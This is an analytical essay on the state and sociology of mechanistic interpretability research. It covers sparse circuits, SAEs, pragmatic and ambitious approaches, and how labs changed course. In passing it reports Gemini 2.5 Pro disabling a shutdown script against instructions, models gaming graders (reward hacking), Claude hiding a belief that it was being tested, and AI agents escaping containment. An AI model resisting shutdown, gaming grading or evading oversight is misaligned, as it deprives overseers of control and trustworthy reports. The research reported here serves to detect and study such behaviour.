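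The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model chooses the matching mark. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses only 9. The other 32 may matter for other text.

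Researchers used their explanation of a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Both predictions held in the full model. Correctly predicting the model's behavior on unfamiliar input is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

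The researchers needed about a day of work to interpret each of three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Computation is a bigger obstacle, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models with similar abilities, both to train and to run. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most advanced ones.

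They have therefore begun to connect sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but are far from explaining the dense model.

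Jacob Drori reproduced the main results and found a problem with the search for small circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that parts of a circuit can play different roles once the search has removed everything around them. A circuit can also behave very differently from the full model on inputs slightly unlike those used in the search. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection because predictions based on it held in the full model, but a small circuit's good performance is not enough by itself to show that it explains the full model. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses language models to study what individual weights do across all the training data instead of on one chosen task.

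### Decomposing weights

Other researchers decompose the weights of an ordinary model instead of its activations. A weight matrix W can be written as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the components leave out. Each component performs one small operation. Given an activation h, it measures how far h points along v and writes that amount of u:

uvᵀh = (v · h)u

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so researchers look for one in which few components matter for any given input. A second network estimates each component's importance, g, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers multiply the component by

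m = g + (1 − g)ξ

where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays as it was. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. If the model's output hardly changes, the components that the network rated as unimportant really were unimportant for that input. Training therefore tests the explanation by intervention from the beginning, whereas circuit tracing does so only at the end.

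Two earlier versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, worked mainly on toy models. The stochastic version tests random changes, which can miss an unusual combination that does serious damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced VPD, which also searches for the most damaging combinations, and applied it to a whole language model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that this model had only four layers, and that VPD's components were uninterpretable in larger models and poor for editing them. That paper proposes a more scalable rival, so it has a reason to emphasise VPD's weaknesses.

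### Interference weights

Circuit tracing would be much more powerful if researchers could read the connections between features once and apply them to every prompt. The direct connection from one feature to another, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature for naming games, and many connected it to features unrelated to games.

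Superposition would explain this. Because the features' directions overlap, two features can have a large virtual weight between them even though the connection does nothing useful. Researchers call these interference weights. A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that the prospects for explaining whole models might depend on whether researchers can ignore these weights.

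In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million possible connections from a current token to a next one. These connections all pass through vectors of 256 numbers and depend on only about 2.1 million weights, so the model can't set each one separately. There are 331 million virtual weights in total, including those that involve features, positions and attention.

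The researchers measured how much each virtual weight changes the output, which they call its effectiveness. For a sample, they also measured

helpfulness = average (error without the weight − error with it)

The token "IN" shows how ranking weights by effectiveness differs from ranking them by size. Its largest direct weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranking by effectiveness moved it far down the list and raised plausible endings such as "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

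Many virtual weights could be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the prediction error by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. The trained model's error is 4.94 lower than that of a model that guesses every token with equal probability, so removing 85 per cent of the weights lost only about 1.4 per cent of that improvement.

But 15 per cent of 331 million is about 50 million, or 17 times as many weights as the original model had. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the virtual weights, roughly the original number, the model performed much worse. A better way of choosing weights might help somewhat. From a sample of 7,765, the researchers estimated that 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but that 13.6 per cent are needed to provide 99 per cent. They concluded that removing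 interference is not enough and that they need better features for describing the model. Their most accurate measurements already take a lot of computation in a model this small, and they don't expect them to scale easily to the largest models.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The quotation-mark circuit is much closer to a full explanation than the 2022 circuit for names in GPT-2 small, which was made up of whole attention heads and failed its hardest completeness test. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained its model to be easy to explain. Still, researchers have shown that they can trace a narrow behaviour down to individual weights and predict when it will fail. They have not done this for everything a language model does, even one with a single layer.

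Researchers can now trace parts of how a large production model reaches a particular answer, which they could not do in 2022, but they still have to leave out a major part of the computation. The circuit for names covered attention but left out the MLPs, and circuit tracing, which does cover the MLPs, takes the attention patterns as given. Reconstruction error was also almost twice as high for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

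Haiku was a lightweight model in 2024, and models at the end of 2026 can do far more. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Judging by the published results, it probably has widened. Researchers understand more than they did in 2022, but most of the detailed progress has been on models that are tiny by current standards.

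Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns in them that recur in larger models. They might instead use bridges to explain only a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Turner and colleagues' results don't settle this question for their one-layer model, which may have no simple structure or may have one that better features would reveal.

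## Do the same oppositions recur inside each camp?

Bottom-up and top-down researchers disagree about where an analysis should begin, while ambitious and pragmatic researchers disagree about what it is for. Abbott's theory is hard to apply to interpretability because a fractal distinction has to be the same at every level, and these are two separate disagreements.

The split over starting point is fractal only if bottom-up and top-down researchers each divide again over whether to begin with components or concepts. The split over purpose is fractal only if the ambitious and pragmatic camps each divide again over whether to seek a near-complete account or accept useful partial understanding.

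### Sorting projects by starting point and purpose

If the two questions are separate, there should be projects with every combination of answers. Lindsey and colleagues' circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku was bottom-up and ambitious. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is too. It found that people can briefly describe the neurons in language models' MLP layers and predict when they will fire.

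Shone and Dunlap also worked bottom-up from neurons, but with the pragmatic aim of producing tools for safety work. The neurons they picked generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in models that had received further training.

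Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is top-down and pragmatic. The researchers began with a concept, reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is graded instead of doing the task. They then built probes that use little compute and can detect it while a model is running.

Projects that are both top-down and ambitious are harder to find. The nearest candidates are two studies by Anthropic, one of emotion concepts and one of the mental workspace in Claude. The emotion study began with a list of emotions chosen in advance. The goal of both studies was understanding, but not a near-complete account of the model.

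| | Ambitious | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | Lindsey and colleagues: circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tigges and colleagues: neurons as units of computation | Shone and Dunlap: neurons for detection, steering and auditing |
| Top-down | No clear example. Nearest: Anthropic's studies of emotion concepts and the workspace | Goodfire: probes for reward hacking |

The gap exists because someone who starts from concepts finds only what they thought to look for, so a near-complete account would require a list of every concept the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. People might do this with simple carrying, but the model used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards, and it would probably not have been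 on anyone's list. An ambitious goal therefore pushes researchers towards bottom-up methods, so the two questions are not completely independent.

Some projects don't fit the table. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read the model's chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. The team didn't examine the model's activations, so the study was neither bottom-up nor top-down.

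The table also works better for classifying projects than for classifying researchers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* has five authors, three of whom had worked on Goodfire's reward hacking probes, which the company published less than two months earlier. The two projects are in opposite corners of the table, whereas the researchers in Abbott's examples usually identify with one side.

### Components and concepts within mechanistic research

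In 2023, Zou and colleagues contrasted bottom-up with top-down interpretability and placed mechanistic interpretability on the bottom-up side. Just over a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divided the mechanistic field into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into components and try to work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they propose concepts that the network might use and look for components that match them. This division is very close to the one between bottom-up and top-down, but it falls within what Zou and colleagues had treated as the bottom-up side.

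A wider definition of the field explains this more simply than a fractal split does. The review counts Zou and colleagues' own work as mechanistic, so the top-down researchers it describes are partly the original rivals, now included in the field, rather than a new group that broke away from the bottom-up side.

Cammarata's essay describes a better candidate, a split between two ways of doing mechanistic interpretability. One is to study the network's own neurons and circuits. The other is to start from hypothesised features and try to extract them all, usually by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Cammarata says the field began with the first approach and fell back on the second because neurons seemed too tangled to understand. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news report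 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The same report quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

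This division repeats the original one only if "top-down" is defined more broadly. Compared with Cammarata, someone who trains an SAE looks somewhat top-down, because they assume that the network represents features as directions, few of which are active at once. Compared with Zou and colleagues, the same person looks bottom-up, because they don't decide in advance to look for honesty or any other concept. Calling them top-down requires the broader definition because an assumption about the form of features is not a concept such as honesty.

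A similar quarrel is harder to find among top-down researchers. They sometimes use components to find a concept, as Anthropic did when it used both SAE features and pairs of prompts to suppress Claude's suspicion that it was being tested. But the same researchers used both sources in one experiment rather than forming rival groups.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a division within top-down, concept-based research. Most of this research looks for concepts in existing models, but some researchers build models around chosen concepts from the start. The review describes the same choice in reverse engineering, where researchers can either take apart an existing model or train one that is easier to take apart. Both sides are therefore divided between explaining models and designing explainable ones, which is a different division from the one between top-down research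 and reverse engineering.

### Curiosity and use among the pragmatists

The DeepMind team divides its own projects into focused ones, where it starts from a proxy task, and exploratory ones, where it starts from curiosity about a promising setting and looks for a task afterwards. The team considers toy models and GPT-2 small too far from current systems to be promising settings, so it holds projects on them to a higher standard.

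The team also divides projects by whether they improve understanding or methods. Debugging a safety problem in a particular model is focused and aims at understanding, while searching large amounts of data for oddities is exploratory and can produce a method. The team thinks most of the useful contributions to safety are methods, because facts about today's models may not apply to later ones. Its example is its own study of how models recognise people and things they know about. Researchers learned something from the study about why models make up facts, but the team thinks it mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration.

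The pragmatists also disagree about how far curiosity should guide research. According to the post, members of the DeepMind team differ on how much priority basic science should have. The post also contrasts the team's approach with that of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which picks an interesting question and tries everything until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful before that. The DeepMind team thinks the group's unusual success justifies its freedom to work this way, but doubts that most researchers should do the same.

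A year later, Lindsey announced priorities for Anthropic's team that combined monitoring with some basic science. So both laboratories moved towards useful work and then had to decide how much basic science to keep.

This split fits Abbott's theory if the recurring opposition is between curiosity and usefulness, which is close to his distinction between pure and applied work. The opposition that divided the ambitious camp from the pragmatic one does not recur, because exploratory researchers aren't trying to produce a near-complete account of a model. Lindsey's basic science is about cognition at a higher level than individual components, and DeepMind's exploratory projects are supposed to show within weeks whether a direction is working. Judging by their public statements, neither team has a faction that wants to return to complete reverse-engineering.

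### A similar turn in universities

Academic researchers have also argued for more useful work. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research partly by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions about something other than interpretability, such as how to train a model or when to trust its output. They rate actionability by concreteness, which is how precisely a paper specifies what someone should do, and validation, which is how well it has shown that doing so helps.

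They rate early research on circuits low on both concreteness and validation because it recommended no particular action, but they still think the field needs such work. A paper can be concrete without validation if it proposes a specific use that nobody has tested. Methods for editing facts in a model, such as ROME, score high on both.

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage of useful results. A researcher can publish a new method without showing that it has a practical use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They also want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, as well as with other interpretability methods. The DeepMind team makes much the same demand.

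However, the two groups disagree about what "useful" means. The DeepMind team wants to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Orgad and colleagues also count improving performance and helping people such as doctors as useful. One of their examples is a project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which has little to do with safety. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some safety researchers object to work that improves performance because it could speed up dangerous developments.

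Orgad and colleagues also discuss a defence of curiosity by the computer scientist David Bau, who argued in December 2025 that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree with him, and say they want usefulness to be a yardstick, not a requirement for every project.

The argument about usefulness has reached both communities that formed when mechanistic interpretability separated from research on natural language processing (NLP). Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote the history of that separation from the NLP side, are among the paper's authors. But the two communities did not separate over usefulness, so this is not an old opposition returning within each half. The two versions of the argument are not independent either, since Orgad and colleagues cite the DeepMind post and draw on a workshop held earlier in 2025. The argument seems more likely to have spread through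 a connected field than to have arisen separately in each half.

At that workshop, which was specifically about actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The figure is not evidence that the division between pure and applied work recurs among the people most committed to application, because some submissions fall short whenever reviewers apply a standard. It would be evidence for Abbott only if the researchers who submitted those papers had formed a group that defended research without applications.

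### What do ambitious researchers disagree about?

Researchers in the ambitious camp disagree mostly about how to decompose a network. Those who trace circuits decompose activations, others decompose weights, and Cammarata thinks the neurons don't need to be decomposed. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train models with few connections, while most of the others study existing models.

Gao and Cammarata also differ over measurement. Gao wants the field to make progress on increasingly strict scores. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the large language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. But he gives the number mainly because early readers wanted one, and he thinks a single score for how clean a network is doesn't matter much.

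With two partial exceptions, none of these disagreements is about whether to seek a near-complete account or settle for useful partial knowledge. The first exception is the neuron research, which has a theoretical half and a practical half, though one project produced both. Shone and Dunlap's work on safety has a companion post that argues, on more theoretical grounds, that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The second exception is training models to be interpretable. Barez and colleagues say this blurs the line between the two positions because it makes a practical change to a model in pursuit of full understanding. They suggest that it may be a separate "Engineering" orientation for now.

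So neither opposition clearly passes the first two tests. The argument about purpose recurs loosely among pragmatists but hardly at all among ambitious researchers. The argument about starting points recurs loosely among bottom-up researchers, but there is little sign of it among top-down researchers.

### Have the pragmatists taken over ambitious concerns?

Remapping begins when one side is defeated. The ambitious programme has lost ground, since the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from it, but it has not disappeared. Goodfire published its neuron research as recently as November 2026.

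The pragmatists have kept some of the old subjects. Google DeepMind's companion post lists the basic science of AI psychology and "model biology", which investigates what drives a model's behaviour. It presents investigating single suspicious acts as a more manageable version of proving that a model is aligned. The DeepMind team also accepts understanding as a goal that proxy tasks can test. It thinks the auditing game, in which researchers look for a model's hidden objective, tests exactly what interpretability aims for.

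The clearest case is the return of reconstruction. The DeepMind team had decided that a lower reconstruction error was a poor measure of an SAE's value. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) used reconstruction to train its autoencoders but judged them by whether they helped people investigate models. The autoencoders revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. On a benchmark in which AI agents have to discover what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the autoencoders did better than those without them. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had earlier led the largest of the studies in which SAE probes did poorly.

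This partly resembles remapping, because an aim of the displaced programme returned in changed form to serve the new one. In Abbott's account, though, the winners are forced to take up subjects they used to attack. The DeepMind pragmatists had themselves worked on SAEs and reverse-engineering, and Lindsey had led the circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept these interests when they changed their minds, so conversion describes what happened better than conquest does.

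Abbott also expects the winners to keep the old name, and the evidence for this is mixed. DeepMind's researchers still call themselves the mechanistic interpretability team, but they don't claim the name for their new approach. Finally, Abbott expects the winners to split into rival groups over the subjects they have inherited. The DeepMind team's disagreement about basic science could develop into such a split, but so far it is only a difference of opinion among colleagues. Abbott thinks a cycle often takes about a generation, so a year is too short to rule out a split.

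### Do the labels depend on the speaker?

The meaning of "mechanistic" has varied widely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) say the approach aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and that this ambition is one of its main distinguishing features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published a year later, includes probes and representation engineering. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues included pragmatic interpretability in a survey of the mechanistic field, although the DeepMind team had described its pragmatic approach as broader than mechanistic interpretability.

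Whether DeepMind's work is mechanistic depends on which definition a person uses, and people who agreed on a definition would mostly agree on the answer. The word is ambiguous, as in the earlier confusion between its technical and cultural meanings, which isn't quite what Abbott means by a relative label. "Tall" is relative in Abbott's sense, because someone can be tall in one family and short in another even if everybody agrees on how to measure height.

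"Pragmatic" works more like a relative label. The DeepMind team is clearly pragmatic compared with Gao. But it distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, whose objective is a real use today, such as catching misuse. The team usually treats a task on today's models as a stand-in for a future problem, so it looks almost academic compared with an engineer who only wants a monitor that works this month. In its post, the DeepMind team praises the work of Lindsey's group as pragmatic, but that group is more willing than the DeepMind team to follow its curiosity. These comparisons hold even when everyone means the same thing by "pragmatic".

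The label "pragmatic" is sometimes used loosely. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an overview of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability. The people it names include Nanda, but also the philosopher David Chalmers and Lee Sharkey, the lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The list is so varied that being on it is weak evidence of a person's position.

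"Pragmatic" is therefore the best support for the test of relative labels, but it is weak support because many ordinary adjectives are also relative. Whether something is called "practical" or "theoretical" would depend on the comparison even in a field that had never split.

### Six orientations instead of pairs

Barez and colleagues' survey is the most important contrary evidence. It divides the field into six orientations, which are research programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs.

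| Orientation | Main aim | How researchers judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without complete understanding | Results on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | Understand completely how a model computes | Explanations that are faithful and predict the model's internal activity |
| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form during training | Measurable signs of the stages in which mechanisms form |
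| Across time | Use the training process to predict and control later behaviour | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its actual mechanisms |
| Automated | Use automated systems to explain models at scale | Coverage, reliability and faithfulness |

The orientations overlap. Researchers can automate a search for circuits because they want complete understanding, or because they need to investigate an incident quickly. Some boundaries are also unclear. An activation oracle is technically a separate model, so using one doesn't count as introspection, but it often starts as a copy of the model it explains.

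The first two orientations on this list differ in purpose, the next two both study training instead of the finished model, and the last two are about who or what does the explaining. Repeatedly splitting the field by one principle would not produce this list. It looks more like differentiation, in which a field acquires new specialties as it takes on new subjects and tools.

Two of the orientations, however, support Abbott. Developmental researchers want a scientific explanation of how a model learns. Researchers who work across time study the same process, but they want to forecast and prevent problems, for example by filtering hazardous information out of the training data. The split between understanding and use therefore reappears among people who study training. Barez and colleagues add that work across time can itself be pragmatic, as when a simple probe is used as an early warning,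 or ambitious, as when the goal is a theory of why training produces a particular circuit. The split then appears at three levels, and this sequence looks more like a fractal than any other in interpretability.

The survey is still a classification, not a history. Barez and colleagues don't describe a fight between the two groups that study training, and they say researchers can combine all six orientations. The categories also depend on who drew them up. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the survey, led the papers that proposed interpretability across time, so she might be more inclined than an outsider to treat it as separate from developmental research.

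### Can any field be sorted into pairs?

A sceptic could say that all these patterns come from looking for them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions that earlier authors have sorted interpretability methods into causal and correlational, supervised and unsupervised, or bottom-up and top-down. The review instead divides the field into three threads: building interpretable models, explaining single decisions, and explaining how models solve whole classes of problems. All of these divisions are reasonable, so someone looking for recurring pairs could choose whichever suited them.

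A rough calculation shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose that any given opposition has a 10 per cent chance of seeming to fit a dispute by accident. If someone has 20 oppositions to choose from, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fits is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the same opposition has to fit a dispute on each of two sides, its chance falls to 1 per cent. But with 20 to choose from, the probability that at least one passes is still

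1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Naming the opposition in advance brings this back to 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters to choose the opposition first and to look at both sides.

By this standard, the clearest apparent recurrences in interpretability are suspect. The division between explaining existing models and designing explainable ones appears in the field as a whole and again within both reverse engineering and concept-based work. It recurs more neatly than either of the oppositions under test, but it emerged only from reading the sources and was not what divided the camps. Someone could equally well describe Gao and Cammarata's difference over scores as Abbott's old argument between positivists and interpretivists.

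A history of the field could fail these tests, so the objection does not defeat them. If ambitious researchers had divided over which parts of a network to study, pragmatic researchers over whether to work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and top-down researchers over how to choose their examples, the field would have split just as often without repeating an opposition. The ambitious side's real disputes over activations, weights and neurons look much like these hypothetical splits.

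## Did results cause the changes of direction?

A result can only have caused a change of direction if researchers knew about it beforehand. The table lists the main results and decisions since 2023 in chronological order.

| Date | Results and criticism | Changes of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Studies at OpenAI and Anthropic can explain few neurons in language models | Many researchers take up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) |
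| May 2024 | A critic objects that SAEs have no proven practical advantage | |
| January–February 2025 | SAEs do badly on *AxBench* and on 113 probing tasks | |
| March 2025 | SAE probes lose to plain probes on harmful requests, but SAEs help auditors find a hidden objective. Anthropic publishes circuit tracing | DeepMind gives SAEs lower priority |
| July 2025 | | Nanda says that the ambitious vision hasn't worked out |
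| September 2025 | Steering exposes misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | OpenAI explains small circuits in sparse models | |
| December 2025 | | DeepMind announces its pragmatic approach, and Gao defends the ambitious one |
| May 2026 | Anthropic publishes natural language autoencoders | |
| Summer 2026 | AI agents break out of containment | |
| October–November 2026 | Goodfire reports that most neurons are understandable | Cammarata argues for studying neurons directly again |
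| December 2026 | | Anthropic's team announces its new priorities |

Some of these decisions came soon after a result, but in other cases researchers had changed their minds before the result they later used as an example.

### Why researchers took up SAEs

Researchers had evidence for turning to SAEs in the first place. Cammarata recalls two discouraging 2023 studies of single neurons. Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. If single neurons made so little sense, it was reasonable to look for features spread across many of them.

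Cammarata now thinks the field misread its evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, which would let later neurons recover the car feature. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. In the retrained model, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original.

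The turn to SAEs may therefore have followed the evidence and still been a mistake. Cammarata's return to neurons also fits the learning account, because he explains what was wrong with the first test instead of just reviving an old method. He had to give up one of his own published findings to do it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, he had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

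### DeepMind's decision on SAEs

DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give SAE research lower priority followed more directly from a result than any of the other changes did. The team had predicted that SAE probes would do better than plain probes on unfamiliar prompts, but the SAE probes did worse. Smith and colleagues announced the decision in the same post as the result, and attributed it to this result and parallel work.

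Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same thing. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs had misled them several times. Whenever they tried hard to find a strong, simple method for comparison, the improvement disappeared. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win", and that hope makes their negative result more convincing.

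The criticism predates these results. In May 2024, *EIS XIII*, a forum post about Anthropic's SAE research, objected that Anthropic had yet to show SAEs beating simpler methods in ways that would help engineers. Its author didn't think the research was misguided, and knew that members of Anthropic's team had heard the objection before. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues thank Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March 2025 post, for being right about many of their points "well before we were". One commenter on that post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of genius worship around Olah.

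The arguments were available before 2025, but DeepMind's researchers changed course only after they had run the comparison themselves. They think they would otherwise have struggled to reach their conclusion with any confidence.

Some evidence favored SAEs. In the auditing game from the same month, one team with an SAE won very quickly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team's one member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started work. The Pacific coast members formed a separate team, which did less well. A follow-up analysis compared eight auditing techniques. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, the two most effective were examining SAE features and searching the training data, although the investigators in this analysis already knew the answer.

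DeepMind's team agreed that SAEs were good for discovery, but it cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. The results changed the team's estimate of how useful SAEs were, but did not show that they had no use.

### DeepMind's wider change

The broader move to pragmatic interpretability is harder to trace to one result. Nanda and colleagues begin their post of 1 December 2025 with the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* Nanda lists it first among the case studies that influenced him. But Anthropic published that experiment in September, and it strengthened a view that he already held. In his interview with Wiblin, recorded on 17 and 21 July, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and summed up his own journey as one from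 "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism".

By July, his team had also had a pragmatic success of its own, the study of why Gemini resisted being shut down.

When Nanda explained the change to 80,000 Hours, he talked about how complicated models had turned out to be. He still thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go, but he no longer saw a realistic way to understand enough of a model to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

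This was a judgement about several years of work, with no single failed prediction behind it, so it is harder to check than the decision on SAEs. In its post, the team attributes the pivot to rapid progress in AI and to the field's record of successes and failures. The team then says the strongest argument is that the new approach seems impactful, a claim that past results can support but not settle.

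### The same evidence at three laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI researchers responded differently to the poor results for SAEs. Circuit tracing could not have been Anthropic's response to these results, because Anthropic published the method in the same month as DeepMind's negative result and must have trained its transcoders earlier.

Anthropic's researchers kept working on features afterwards. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied how to predict which features will steer a model. A month later, Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a new type of SAE and described SAEs in general as a valuable tool. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues also kept the goal of full understanding, but pursued it by training sparse models.

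The laboratories could reasonably respond differently to the same evidence because they had different goals. A plain probe can replace an SAE for detecting harmful requests, but not for working out the steps by which a model reached an answer, because a probe doesn't describe any steps.

Two laboratories can agree about the evidence and still choose differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that both initially give SAE research a 40 per cent chance of producing the best monitor and a 20 per cent chance of leading to a near-complete account of a model. After the tests, both lower these chances to 10 and 18 per cent respectively. They differ only in how much they value the two outcomes. Each laboratory calculates the value of the research by multiplying the chance of each outcome by its value and adding the two results.

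| | Value of the monitor | Value of the full account | SAE research before | SAE research after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Laboratory B | 2 | 30 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

If some other project is worth 4 to each of them, A should switch and B should carry on. Further tests of SAEs as monitors would hardly affect B's decision, because the research would still be worth 5.4 to B even if the first chance fell to zero.

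Results can show which method is best for a task without showing which research programme to pursue. The critique *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes understanding and intervention as separate measures of success, and warns that the second could displace the first.

However, some evidence should matter to everyone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses cases in which SAEs, probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

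If a method explains a random network as convincingly as a trained one, neither an ambitious nor a pragmatic researcher should trust its explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. They also mention that groups of neuroscientists have reached different results when studying the same question with the same data. So laboratories might have read the evidence on SAEs differently even if they had shared a goal.

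### Did researchers think time was running out?

Some people in the mechanistic community may have given up reverse-engineering in 2025 because they expected powerful AI to arrive soon, which would leave less time for a slow programme to succeed. A general fear of AI can't explain the change, because many people in the community already feared powerful AI when they joined and chose reverse-engineering anyway.

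Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind recommend pragmatic work partly because artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be fairly close. They argue that if it is, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so lessons from current models should carry over. They accept that someone who expects a very different kind of AI might prefer more basic research.

Wiblin opened the July 2025 interview by asking how interpretability would help if AGI arrived around 2030. But Nanda did not mention a deadline when he explained why he had changed his mind. His doubts about full understanding seem to have come from the research itself, and a short deadline would then have made changing direction seem more urgent.

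### Company demand

Demand from inside AI companies explains more of Anthropic's change of direction. Before Lindsey's announcement, the interpretability team had put a lot of work into investigating misbehaviour by AI models, including an incident involving cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey also wants to be able to explain the causes of such misbehaviour clearly to the public. Other companies felt similar pressure. *Media Monitor* reports that revelations over the summer about escaped AI agents had made the industry eager for better oversight.

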